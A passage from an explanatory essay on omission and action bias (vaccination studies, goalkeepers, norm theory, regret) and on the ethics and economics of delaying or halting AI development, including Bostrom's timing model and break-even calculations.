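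Participants still rated causing harm by acting as more immoral than causing it by not acting, by about 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, where a *standard deviation* measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. They also rated the people who acted as more responsible, by 0.40 to 0.53 standard deviations, and thought those people did more to cause the harm and intended it more, by 0.21 to 0.58. Because participants inferred different intentions, some of the extra blame may have been reasonable. The experiment is a good replication of the difference in blame, but weaker evidence that the whole difference is an error.

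Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) then combined the available experiments in a *meta-analysis*, a statistical summary of many studies. They included 49 effects from 21 samples and found an overall effect of *g* = 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. For experiments that compare two separate groups, *g* is:

*g* = (average rating of the act − average rating of the omission) / standard deviation × a correction for small samples

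The correction is close to 1 unless the samples are very small. Suppose that, on average, one group rates the immorality of a harmful act at 60 out of 100 and another group rates the equivalent omission at 51. If the standard deviation within each group is 20, *g* is about 9/20 = 0.45.

This is a modest effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person judging the act would be harsher than a randomly chosen person judging the omission about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. The confidence interval runs from about 54 to 71 times in 100, so the average effect could be barely noticeable or fairly large. A common rule of thumb treats an effect size of 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium, though Feldman and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the meta-analysis, called the effects strong.

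The average also combines different kinds of experiments. The effects were stronger for morality and blame than for decisions, which matches the gap between the tennis story and the medical choices. The studies showed some signs of *publication bias*, journals' tendency to publish studies that find an effect and leave out those that don't. Tests for this bias gave mixed results, and the effect remained after most corrections. The studies were too few to establish which circumstances make the effect larger or smaller.

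The difference in judgement seems to extend beyond physical harm. DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, asked about twelve offences, in areas including property, food and group loyalty. People judged the omission less wrong than the action for all twelve.

### The dispute over vaccination

The evidence about choice is more disputed. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that the vaccination studies had not shown a general reluctance to vaccinate, or that such a reluctance would be a bias if it existed. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the vaccine and the disease were equally risky, and a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate.

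The majority's acceptance of the vaccine is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people prefer inaction, because even a slight preference for inaction should lead someone to refuse when the risks are equal. The minority who refused may still have been biased toward inaction, though some of them may have had other reasons.

Connolly and Reb also tested the earlier questionnaires in experiments and concluded that the questions could make it look as if most people opposed vaccination when they did not. One complaint, as Jamison and colleagues explain it, is that the questionnaires asked people for the exact risk at which they would change their minds, when a simple choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating might be easier to answer accurately. The low answers about the failing vaccine give some support to this complaint, because people set a cautious limit even when the vaccine couldn't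 kill.

Connolly and Reb had another explanation for the choices they saw, which was that people seemed to choose whatever they expected to regret least if things went badly. This led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Few mentioned action or inaction as such when they explained their choices.

In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov (2004) ran new experiments designed to meet the criticisms and again found omission bias. Prentice and Koehler had proposed in *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making* that people react more strongly to abnormal circumstances, which can look like omission bias when inaction is normal. Baron and Ritov tested this and found a small effect of this kind, but it couldn't explain the omission bias.

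Their reply also conceded some points. They concluded that the bias depends largely on whether a person causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether the person acts. They found that people differ a lot and that some show action bias. They argued that omission bias is still a concern if only a substantial minority have it. This is reasonable for vaccination, where a minority who refuse can leave a whole population less protected. The reply was only partly a concession, since Ritov and Baron had written in 1990 that most subjects in their studies showed no bias.

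Studies of real parents offer limited support. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed readers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Parents who had not vaccinated their children showed more omission bias, even after allowing for how dangerous they thought the vaccine was. *When taking action means accepting responsibility* found that parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority and expected to feel more to blame for side effects.

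Both results are correlations, and parents who have already refused a vaccine may adopt principles that justify their refusal. By contrast, Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020) studied 202 women and found no omission bias in how the women rated or remembered vaccine side effects compared with disease symptoms (*No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*).

The claim that most people would rather accept the risk of a disease than the smaller risk of a vaccine is poorly supported. There is good evidence that people blame others less for harmful omissions than for harmful actions, and reasonable evidence that a minority will accept extra risk to avoid causing harm directly. There is much weaker evidence that people dislike acting in general, regardless of how the harm comes about.

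### Starting or stopping something dangerous

Nobody ran these experiments on people in charge of dangerous technology, so applying them takes some guesswork. The closest match to the vaccine decision would be one in which acting could itself kill. For example, a city's ambulance service might use a faulty AI system to choose routes. Leaving the system on would cause about 10 deaths from delays, and shutting it down would cause about 6 during the changeover. Some managers would leave it on because the 6 deaths would feel like their own doing.

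The same managers might have refused to install the system. If the old method killed 10 people a year and the new system would kill 6, installing it would again make the managers the cause of the 6 deaths. Omission bias can therefore delay both starting something dangerous and stopping it. It is not a general preference for caution, so a person who was slow to approve a technology won't necessarily be quick to shut it down.

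The prediction is less clear for the director of a training run. If the director halts the run, a careless rival may cause an incident, and if the run continues, somebody may misuse the finished model. In both cases the harm comes indirectly, through someone else's decisions, so the distinction between direct and indirect harm, which Baron and Ritov consider most important, doesn't clearly favour either option. The run would continue without the director, which does favour letting it go on. The reluctance to halt may therefore be weaker than the reluctance to vaccinate.

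The director's role could further weaken the tendency to judge harm from inaction more lightly. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people favoured action when the decision-maker was in a position of responsibility. A written record might also weaken it. If the director has to sign a form saying "I have read the test results and will let the run continue", others can see that the director made a choice, and they may judge the omission almost as harshly as an act.

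But how people assign blame may be a poor guide to what they would choose. Most students judged John's silence more lightly, yet when students chose between medical risks, they rarely preferred the more harmful omission. The questions were too different for an exact comparison. An important difference is that John wanted to hurt his opponent, while a director considering a halt is presumably trying to prevent harm and may care more about the size of the risk than about whether action or inaction would cause the harm.

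Even a director without omission bias has a reason to let the run continue if they expect the board to forgive an accident more readily than an expensive halt.

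## Why people sometimes act when waiting is better

The director could also make the opposite mistake and order a halt that raises the overall risk, because doing nothing after a worrying test feels wrong. The best-known study of experts acting too often is about football goalkeepers. Its main result is doubtful, but the theory behind it explains how the same person can be too slow to act in one situation and too quick in another.

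### Goalkeepers and penalty kicks

In a penalty kick, one player shoots from 11 metres with only the goalkeeper in the way. The ball arrives in about half a second, so the goalkeeper usually has to choose whether to jump left, jump right or stay in the centre before seeing where it is going. *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) uses recordings of 311 penalties from top leagues and championships. Three judges noted where each ball went and what the goalkeeper did. The final sample has 286 kicks, after excluding 18 that missed the goal and 7 on which the judges disagreed too much.

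Goalkeepers jumped on 93.7% of these penalty kicks, although 28.7% of the balls went to the middle third of the goal. The table gives the number of kicks saved, with left and right from the goalkeeper's perspective.

| Goalkeeper | Ball to the left | Ball to the centre | Ball to the right | All kicks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jumped left | 16 of 54 | 4 of 41 | 0 of 46 | 20 of 141 (14.2%) |
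| Stayed in the centre | 0 of 1 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 7 | 6 of 18 (33.3%) |
| Jumped right | 0 of 37 | 1 of 31 | 15 of 59 | 16 of 127 (12.6%) |

Goalkeepers who stayed saved a third of the kicks, more than twice the share saved by those who jumped. If staying and jumping were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 times in 100. Bar-Eli and colleagues concluded that goalkeepers would do best to stay and that their jumping showed action bias. They found this especially striking because goalkeepers make this decision regularly, with a lot of money at stake, whereas most research on these biases uses hypothetical questions.

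But a goalkeeper who always stayed could not expect to save 33.3%. When goalkeepers did stay, 10 of the 18 kicks came to the centre, about twice the usual share. They may have stayed because something in the kicker's run-up suggested a central shot. A fairer estimate assumes that kicks go left, centre and right in their usual proportions (32.2%, 28.7% and 39.2%) whatever the goalkeeper does:

- staying: 0.287 × 0.60 = 17.2% saved
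- jumping left: 0.322 × 0.296 + 0.287 × 0.098 = 12.3% saved
- jumping right: 0.392 × 0.254 + 0.287 × 0.032 = 10.9% saved

Staying put still has the highest save rate, but its lead over jumping left falls from about 19 saves per 100 kicks to about 5. That lead depends on the 60% save rate for central kicks, which comes from only 10 kicks. Staying beats jumping left if the true rate is above about 43%, but 6 saves out of 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, so these data can't establish that staying was better.

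Kickers would also adapt if goalkeepers always stayed, by aiming for the sides, where the goalkeepers who stayed saved none of 8 kicks. By the same arithmetic, staying would stop being the best choice once the share of central kicks fell from 29% to about 21%. Game theorists would look for a *mixed-strategy equilibrium*, in which both players vary their choices unpredictably and neither could do better by changing how often they make each one. Bar-Eli and colleagues acknowledged this and limited their claim to how kickers currently behave. Goalkeepers therefore shouldn't always stay, but if staying really did save more kicks at present, they should do it more often until kickers responded.

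Earlier research by Palacios-Huerta found that professionals choose between left and right much as the equilibrium predicts. *Game Plan* (2020) reproduced several of the key results with 12,399 penalty kicks. But Palacios-Huerta's analysis left out the centre, so it can't show whether goalkeepers jump too often.

A newer data set gives more reason to doubt that goalkeepers should stand still. Bransen, Janssen and Davis (2025), in *Stop Guessing*, analysed 7,872 penalties. Kickers who had chosen their spot in advance aimed for the centre in only 11.5% of all penalties. The remaining kickers watched the goalkeeper first, and could presumably have shot past one who wasn't moving. A motionless goalkeeper would therefore save at most about 12% of shots on target, while the goalkeepers in this data set saved 16.8%. (The motionless goalkeeper might do somewhat better if the researchers drew "the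 centre" more narrowly than Bar-Eli and colleagues did.)

There is a better case for waiting briefly and then diving. Goalkeepers who dive early can reach further, but those who wait learn more about where the ball is going. Bransen and colleagues calculated that goalkeepers should wait on 87.1% of kicks, but found that they waited on only 38.5%. The researchers think the likely explanation for this gap is physical. Not every goalkeeper can wait and still reach the ball, and the calculation treats them all alike. Similarly, an AI company that waits for another test learns more about its model but has less time to respond, and some companies can respond faster than others. A particular company might therefore be right not to wait, even if waiting were best on average.

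The most direct challenge to the original claim comes from Singh and Mukherjee (2026), in *Replication*, who re-examined it and concluded that "jumping is not a sub-optimal action for goalkeepers" and that frequent jumping is not a sign of bias. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of repeated studies, classes their result as "statistically successful but flawed" in its entry on *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*. That label fits a study that finds the same pattern but doesn't support the original conclusion. Although the penalty research is good evidence that goalkeepers normally jump, it gives little reason to think they make fewer saves by doing so.

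### How norm theory explains both biases

Bar-Eli and colleagues had a reason to expect too much jumping, which came from norm theory. Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, set out to explain, among other things, why some bad results provoke stronger feelings than others that are just as bad. Their explanation has four steps:

1. A bad result brings alternatives to mind. Some are memories of similar events, and others are imagined versions in which things went differently.
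2. People find some features of an event easier to change in imagination than others. In particular, they tend to replace something unusual with what usually happens, and seldom do the reverse.
3. If replacing the unusual feature would have led to a better result, that better result seems close, and what actually happened seems abnormal.
4. The more easily people can imagine the better result, the more strongly they react to the bad one.

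Kahneman and Tversky tested the second step with a story about Mr Jones, who dies when a drugged teenager drives a truck through a red light. In one version, Jones left work at his usual time but took an unusual route along the shore. In the other, he took his usual route but left early to do some chores. Subjects completed the thought "If only..." as his family might have. Of the answers that mentioned his route or timing, more than 80% changed the unusual one back to normal, although neither choice was careless.

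More recent work supports the link with regret. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) repeated three classic experiments in two preregistered studies with 684 people. People again expected more regret when a bad result followed unusual behaviour than when it followed routine behaviour.

Norm theory can explain both biases because what counts as routine varies. When someone departs from the routine and things go badly, it is easy to imagine them having followed it, so their choice feels like a mistake. In many situations the routine is to leave things alone, and intervening is what feels like the mistake. But goalkeepers facing a penalty routinely jump, so one who stands still while the ball goes into the corner seems not to have tried, while one who jumps the wrong way seems unlucky.

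The theory can explain choices as well as feelings only if people foresee their regret and try to avoid it. Connolly and Reb's vaccination research gives this some support, since people seemed to choose whatever they expected to regret least. Avoiding regret is not always a mistake, because people care about how they feel. But a goalkeeper who makes fewer saves in order to avoid embarrassment lets his team down.

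Bar-Eli and colleagues checked the explanation by surveying 32 of the 36 leading goalkeepers in Israel. Twenty-five considered jumping more normal than staying in the centre, and 7 thought the opposite. The goalkeepers also rated from 1 to 10 how bad they would feel if they conceded a goal after jumping left, jumping right or staying. Seventeen gave all three the same rating, which was the maximum for 15 of them. Of the other 15 goalkeepers, 11 said they would feel worse after staying and 4 after jumping.

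The survey supports the claim about what is normal much better than the claim about feelings. Only about a third of the goalkeepers reported the predicted feeling, and by the researchers' test, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 about 7 times in 100. The scale may have hidden differences among those who chose the maximum, but the survey provides no evidence of any.

If norm theory is right, routines can also sustain themselves. Bar-Eli and colleagues point out that when most people act, a bad outcome feels worse after doing nothing, so people act more and the routine grows stronger. A habit of doing nothing can persist in the same way. An industry could therefore keep up a fast or slow pace long after the original reasons for it had gone.

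Baron and Ritov's 2004 experiments showed that norm theory can't fully account for omission bias. The theory seems to explain people's regret about their own decisions better than their reluctance to harm others. It also risks explaining every choice after the fact. Someone who sees a company halt can say that halting must have been normal there, and would have said the same of continuing if the company had continued. The theory makes a prediction only if researchers establish what is normal before they look at the choice, as they tried to do in the survey of goalkeepers.

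### Regret after an earlier success or failure

The classic finding is that people expect more regret after action than after inaction. In a scenario that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1982, Paul owns shares in company A and considers switching to company B, but doesn't. George switches from company B to company A. Each learns that he would have been $1,200 better off with shares in company B. Most subjects thought George would feel more regret.

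Paul and George had no particular reason to act. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (2002), Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues suspected that the result would change if they had one. The researchers told some students about two football coaches, Steenland and Straathof, whose teams had both lost their previous match 4–0. Steenland fields three new players for the next match and Straathof keeps the same team. Both lose again, 3–0. Other students read that the teams had won their previous match, or read nothing about it.

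Across three experiments with 390 students, the previous result changed the answer:

| Previous match | More regret for the coach who changed the team | More regret for the coach who kept it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Won | 91% | 9% |
| Not mentioned | 78% | 22% |
| Lost | 31% | 69% |

Judgements of responsibility help to explain the reversal. In one experiment, students rated each coach's responsibility for the latest defeat from 1 to 7. After an earlier loss, the coach who had kept the same team was rated 5.2 on average, and the coach who had changed it 3.2. After an earlier win, the coach who had changed the team was rated more responsible, at 4.6 against 2.9. The students seem to have held a coach more responsible for the defeat when his decision was hard to justify.

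An earlier loss made inaction more regrettable only when the loss was a reason to change something. In another experiment, students compared two coaches of amateur teams, only one of whom made changes after a loss. When the loss was to another amateur team, 38 of 50 students expected the coach who made no changes to feel more regret. The students split almost evenly, 27 to 23, when the loss was to a leading professional team, from which an amateur coach can learn little about whether the team needs changing.

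This result makes the reversal look less like an error. A heavy defeat by an equal opponent is evidence that the team is weak, so a coach who ignores it may reasonably feel some regret. Acting would be a bias if the coach made changes that were no better than keeping the same team, only to avoid that regret.

The effect is also specific to regret. After an earlier loss, 37 of 50 students expected the coach who had changed the team to be more *disappointed*, because the changes had raised his hopes. For this reason, Zeelenberg and colleagues argue that researchers should ask about particular emotions. The goalkeepers were asked only how "bad" they would feel, so their answers may have mixed several emotions.

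These students were all predicting how a fictional coach would feel. When researchers asked people about their own recent regrets, they named actions and inactions about equally often. Zeelenberg and colleagues suggest that people know why they made their own choices and can defend them, whereas these stories often give no reasons for the characters' choices.

Regret over acting or waiting may also depend on how much time has passed. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, describes a 2022 replication by Yeung and Feldman with 988 Americans. In three of its four experiments, people associated action with relatively more regret in the short term and inaction with relatively more in the long term, though the effects were weaker than in the original 1994 research. The experiment that failed to replicate asked about people's own regrets, so the pattern may reflect how people imagine regret more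 than how they experience it.

### Taking pleasure in making things better

Besides regret, action bias may also come from what Patt and Zeckhauser argue is a liking for affecting outcomes when there is something to gain. In their survey question about two environmental sites, described earlier, helping either site required action, so the answers mainly show that people prefer producing a gain to preventing a loss.

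Patt and Zeckhauser also report "strong action bias", in which people choose to produce a gain even though it requires imposing a loss. For example, a town might be able to clean one lake only by diverting its pollution into another, equally valuable lake. Leaving both lakes alone would be just as good, so preferring to divert the pollution would show that people like making an improvement happen. This is closer to acting for its own sake, but the decisions were hypothetical, and respondents might have been less willing to divert the pollution if they had to face the people living by the second lake.

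This explanation and norm theory make different predictions. If people act to avoid regret, they should act most readily where action is normal or where something has just gone wrong. If they act because they enjoy making improvements, they should do so even where nobody expects it, as long as they can point to an improvement. The second motive would tend to favour building AI over pausing it, because people can see a new model helping doctors but can't see an accident that a pause prevented. This is speculation, but it suggests that an urge to act need not make people quicker to intervene against danger. Patt and Zeckhauser observe elsewhere that environmental decisions often involve small, poorly defined probabilities and scenarios that are hard to imagine, which is also true of many decisions about AI.

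### When halting or continuing would feel worse

Norm theory predicts that at an AI company where building is normal, stopping would feel worse than continuing if both led to equally bad results. After a visible incident, failing to respond would feel worse than responding. These predictions are inferences from research on subjects such as shares and football, and no one has measured the effect in AI companies.

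Suppose the company in the earlier example starts a new training run every few months and almost never stops one. If the director halts the current run, and a less careful rival then takes the lead and causes a serious incident, everyone can easily imagine the director letting the run continue, as the company usually does. If the director lets the run continue and it causes an equally serious incident, the decision looks routine. A director who foresees these reactions may let the run continue even when halting is safer.

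The same feelings could encourage the director to start the next run, even though starting it is an action. Norm theory therefore predicts a push towards building whether the run needs approval or goes ahead by default. In the paired-frame test, a director who approves the run in one frame and declines to stop it in the other would appear to consistently prefer the run, even if they were only following the company's routine. To detect the routine's influence, researchers would have to vary what is normal, for example by telling some directors that similar companies often halt runs and others that they rarely do. Both groups would have to face the same risks and know that the other companies had no better information than they did.

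A visible incident could suddenly change what seems normal. If one of the company's models helped someone attack a hospital's computers, people would expect a response, much as they expected the losing coach to change the team. If a second incident followed, a director who had let the next run continue would probably feel worse than one who had halted it. Kahneman and Miller also propose that people more easily imagine changes in whatever they are paying attention to. News coverage of the company might therefore make its choices seem more important than those of the hospital or the attacker.

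The experiment with amateur and professional teams suggests that not every incident would have this effect. An accident at a rival with a similar model would give the director a reason to look again at the current run, but one caused by a type of software the company doesn't use would be much less informative and should create less pressure to respond.

Pressure to respond may not lead to a halt. Bar-Eli and colleagues conjecture that when an economy is doing badly, a government or central bank may be tempted to "do something" even if the benefits might not outweigh the risks, because it can then say that it tried. An AI company could similarly announce a new committee or rush out a filter that blocks a few harmful requests. Part of the motive would be to avoid blame or win public approval, which are incentives rather than biases.

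Halting after an incident is often sensible, because the incident is evidence about the danger. In the earlier case, continuing carries a 4 in 100 risk of a serious incident and halting carries about 5 in 100. If an accident elsewhere exposes a flaw that the company's model shares, the director might raise the risk of continuing to 8 in 100, and halting could easily be the safer choice. But if engineers had already found and fixed the flaw, both estimates would stay the same, and halting just because of the accident would be action bias.

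## Good reasons for treating action and inaction differently

Treating action and inaction differently is a bias only when no good reason supports it. Philosophers and economists have proposed several such reasons: doing harm may be worse than allowing it, people may not have agreed to a risk, some losses are permanent, and waiting can bring information. Any of these could excuse a director who answers "no" to both versions of the question in the paired-frame test, but only if the reason applies to one version and not the other.

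### Doing harm and allowing it

James Rachels argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his pair of cases, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Most people struggle to see a moral difference between the two men. Rachels concluded that when a killing does seem worse than letting someone die, something else about the case must explain it.

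Warren Quinn thought this misunderstood the distinction, which in his view affects how strong a justification someone needs. Smith and Jones have no justification, so their cases can't show the difference. He compared it to privacy rights. Your right to keep the police out of your home is easier to override than your right to keep out other citizens, but a police break-in without good reason is at least as bad as anyone else's.

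The difference between action and inaction appears when harming someone would do some good. Frances Kamm imagines driving five people to hospital for anti-venom while a healthy person blocks the road. Running that person over seems wrong, even to save the five. Quinn's explanation is that if others were allowed to kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community.

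By this reasoning, an AI company can't justify building a dangerous model just by predicting that it will save slightly more people than it kills. The people it might kill have a stronger claim than the people it might cure, so the expected benefits would have to be much larger than the expected harm. Someone who declines to build the model needs less justification.

Mogensen and MacAskill raise a serious problem for this view in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021). Everyday actions have large consequences that nobody can foresee. Crossing a street might set off a chain of events that kills someone decades later, and might equally prevent a death. If causing a death counts for more than preventing one, it seems we should do as little as possible, which is absurd. Charlotte Unruh's reply depends on whether an action raises anyone's risk of harm, judged beforehand. Crossing a street doesn't noticeably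 raise that risk, but training a model that can write cyberattacks might.

The distinction between action and inaction gives the director of a training run less of an excuse than it first appears to. Suppose you poisoned a teapot this morning and can either warn the person about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. Nathan Hanna's intuition is that you must give the warning, even though you should normally save five people rather than one. People seem to have a special duty to stop harm they set in motion. A company that started a dangerous run therefore has a stronger duty to halt it than a bystander would, even if letting it continue requires no action.

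### Risks that people have not agreed to

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A canal bridge ahead has begun to rise, and the driver asks whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sensible passenger would refuse.

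Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the AI model GPT-5. The driver at least asked the passengers, but Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström thought the release might endanger. There was also no reliable estimate of the danger.

The example makes a good case for asking the passengers, but the benefit is tiny. They might answer differently if one of them were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the canal. Häggström acknowledges that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but argues that the much greater possible harm still makes restraint more important.

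It is also unclear what asking everyone would involve. If each person could veto a project, almost nothing that affects many people could go ahead, and most of the technology that has made societies richer would have been blocked. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks the term "informed consent" doesn't fit when people can't opt out. Häggström accepts the difficulty and asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

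But people who would die during a delay haven't agreed to the delay. If everyone could veto a launch, it is not obvious why a dying patient couldn't veto a pause. One answer is that people have a right not to be killed but no comparable right to a cure that does not exist yet. The argument from consent therefore depends partly on the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

Even people who consent to some risk of extinction may not consent to the total risk from repeated AI releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

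### Permanent losses and the value of waiting

Economists have a more precise argument for holding back that doesn't depend on a distinction between doing and allowing. *Quasi-option value* is what a decision-maker gains by learning more before making an irreversible commitment. The argument requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The OECD traces the idea to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry.

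Suppose a company is considering publishing a model's files, which it could never take back. The model has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing $10 million in benefits, and a 10% chance of being used by criminals to do $60 million of damage. The expected value of publishing now is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = $3 million. A three-month test would show whether the model is safe, and the delay would cost $1 million. Publishing only if the model passes is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = $8 million. The company should wait, even though publishing immediately would do more good than harm on average.

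The result changes if the company can reverse its decision. For example, it could offer the model through an online service and switch it off once criminals had done $5 million of damage. Launching immediately would then be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = $8.5 million, which is slightly better than waiting for the test.

The source of the information also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not development went ahead. If only real use could reveal the danger, the company would learn nothing in those three months and lose $1 million.

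Gans (2025) argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that when regulators learn about harms from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better because problems surface sooner and people can respond sooner. He finds that the case is stronger when adoption is potentially reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also assume that society learns about the risks over time, but in their model the best path is to adopt the technology gradually at first and speed up later.

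Learning through use works well for harms such as fraud or bad medical advice, because people survive them and can make corrections, but it works badly for a harm that would kill everyone. Some questions about such harms can be studied in advance, though people don't always wait for the answer. Häggström recounts that before the first nuclear test in 1945, three physicists examined whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They found this very unlikely, and the test went ahead even though they called further work "highly desirable" in their report.

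Waiting can also cause permanent losses. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too, such as money spent on equipment with only one use. The death of a patient before a treatment arrives is also permanent, and the largest estimates of the harm from delaying AI come from counting such deaths.

### The argument that forgoing AI is deadly

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, because of these deaths, forgoing *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than people) cannot count as the safe option. He rejects the comparison between building it and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient tomorrow, but without it the disease eventually will.

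He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Launching raises the quality-adjusted life expectancy of people alive today if:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

The symbols mean:

- *x*: the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone
- *m*₀: a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence
- *m*₁: a person's yearly chance of dying after a successful launch
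- *q*₀ and *q*₁: the quality of a year of life before and after a successful launch

Someone with a constant yearly chance *m* of dying can expect to live 1/*m* years. Without superintelligence, a person can therefore expect *q*₀/*m*₀ quality-adjusted years. Launching gives them a 1 − *x* chance of surviving, after which they can expect *q*₁/*m*₁ quality-adjusted years. Launching increases the expected total if (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, which rearranges to the inequality.

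Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, so *m*₀ is 1/40. He also assumes that superintelligence would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a developed country, which makes *m*₁ about 1/1,400 and life expectancy about 1,400 years. If life is no better than before, *q*₀ and *q*₁ cancel out, and the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Launching would raise life expectancy as long as the probability that it kills everyone is below this limit.

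This limit depends heavily on the medical gains. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Most of the apparent case for accepting an extreme risk therefore comes from assuming that AI would almost end ageing, which some people expect but nobody has shown.

### Why the same model can recommend delay

Launching an AI system now can be better than never launching it but worse than launching it next year. A heart patient might reasonably wait for a more skilful surgeon. Similarly, in Bostrom's timing model, each year of safety research before the launch lowers its risk, but more people die of other causes in the meantime.

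His assumptions imply that it is better to wait as long as the risk is above (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*), where *k* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk shrinks by 10% a year, *k* is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. A risk that starts at 20% would take about eight months to fall that far. The threshold is lower than the 97% limit because it allows for going ahead later, not only now or never.

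The table gives some of the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

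Slow research can favour an immediate launch because waiting achieves little, while very fast research favours a short wait because it soon finishes most of the work. The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch now, but if people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years.

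The model also overstates the harm of short delays. A constant 2.5% yearly chance of dying gives the right average remaining life of 40 years, but only about 0.76% of people die each year, because much of the world's population is young. Using that rate lowers the threshold from 19% to about 6%. The appropriate threshold is between the two, since people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged. If the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, the best delay would then be several years instead of eight months.

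Bostrom favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and pausing just before full deployment, because researchers could then study the real system. In one version of his model, the risk starts at 20% and falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the risk begins this slower decline. Adding safety tests lengthens the average wait in some scenarios and shortens it in others, because good results justify an earlier launch.

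The argument for a late pause depends on that burst of progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing for research early with pausing once models are stronger. Stronger models might make the research more productive, and early findings might not apply to later models. If neither is true, the early pause is better because it protects more of the development that follows. Even if both are true, the danger before the late pause may be too great to justify waiting.

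Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as coming too early, pushing work towards less careful developers or becoming permanent by accident. He suggests that people might keep postponing a launch, like a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but always decides "not today". The swimmer's reluctance resembles omission bias, though Bostrom attributes it to people giving too much weight to immediate downsides. He expects competition to prevent endless postponement unless a single developer or international body controls the decision.

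### A break-even point for one year's delay

A rougher calculation estimates how much a delay must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, which is 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. If AI would have prevented all these deaths, and only people alive now count, a year's delay must cut the risk by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

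Suppose launching today carries a 5% risk of killing everyone. That is 0.05 × 8.2 billion = 410 million expected deaths. Delaying a year for research would lead to 62 million deaths. If the research lowers the risk to 4%, launching then would add about 326 million expected deaths among the remaining 8.14 billion people. The total would be 388 million, about 22 million fewer than from launching today. If the research lowers the risk only to 4.5%, the total would be about 428 million, about 18 million more than from launching today.

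The break-even point assumes:

- AI would end all of these deaths at once, including those from accidents and violence
- a year's delay postpones the launch by exactly a year and has no other effects
- a failed launch kills everyone, and a successful one kills nobody
- every death counts equally, whatever the person's age

The first assumption is the least realistic. If AI could prevent only half the deaths, the break-even point would fall to about 0.38 percentage points. A slow rollout would matter less than one might expect, because even if treatments took ten years to reach patients, delaying the launch by a year would still delay the treatments by a year, and patients who could have lived would die in that later year.

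On this calculation, the case for a year's delay depends almost entirely on whether safety research can reduce the risk by 0.76 percentage points in that time. If the risk is 20%, a fall to about 19% is enough. If the risk is already below 0.76%, no amount of safety research can justify the delay. People who disagree about delay may therefore disagree about the size of the danger or the speed of research rather than the value of present lives.

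### Replies to Bostrom's argument

An obvious reply is that the calculation ignores future generations. Häggström cites Bostrom's own conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future people. If their lives counted as much as present ones, a delay that led to 62 million deaths would be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by about 6 in a billion. Häggström doubts that such numbers are necessary in arguments about AI, since the risk to people alive today is reason enough for concern.

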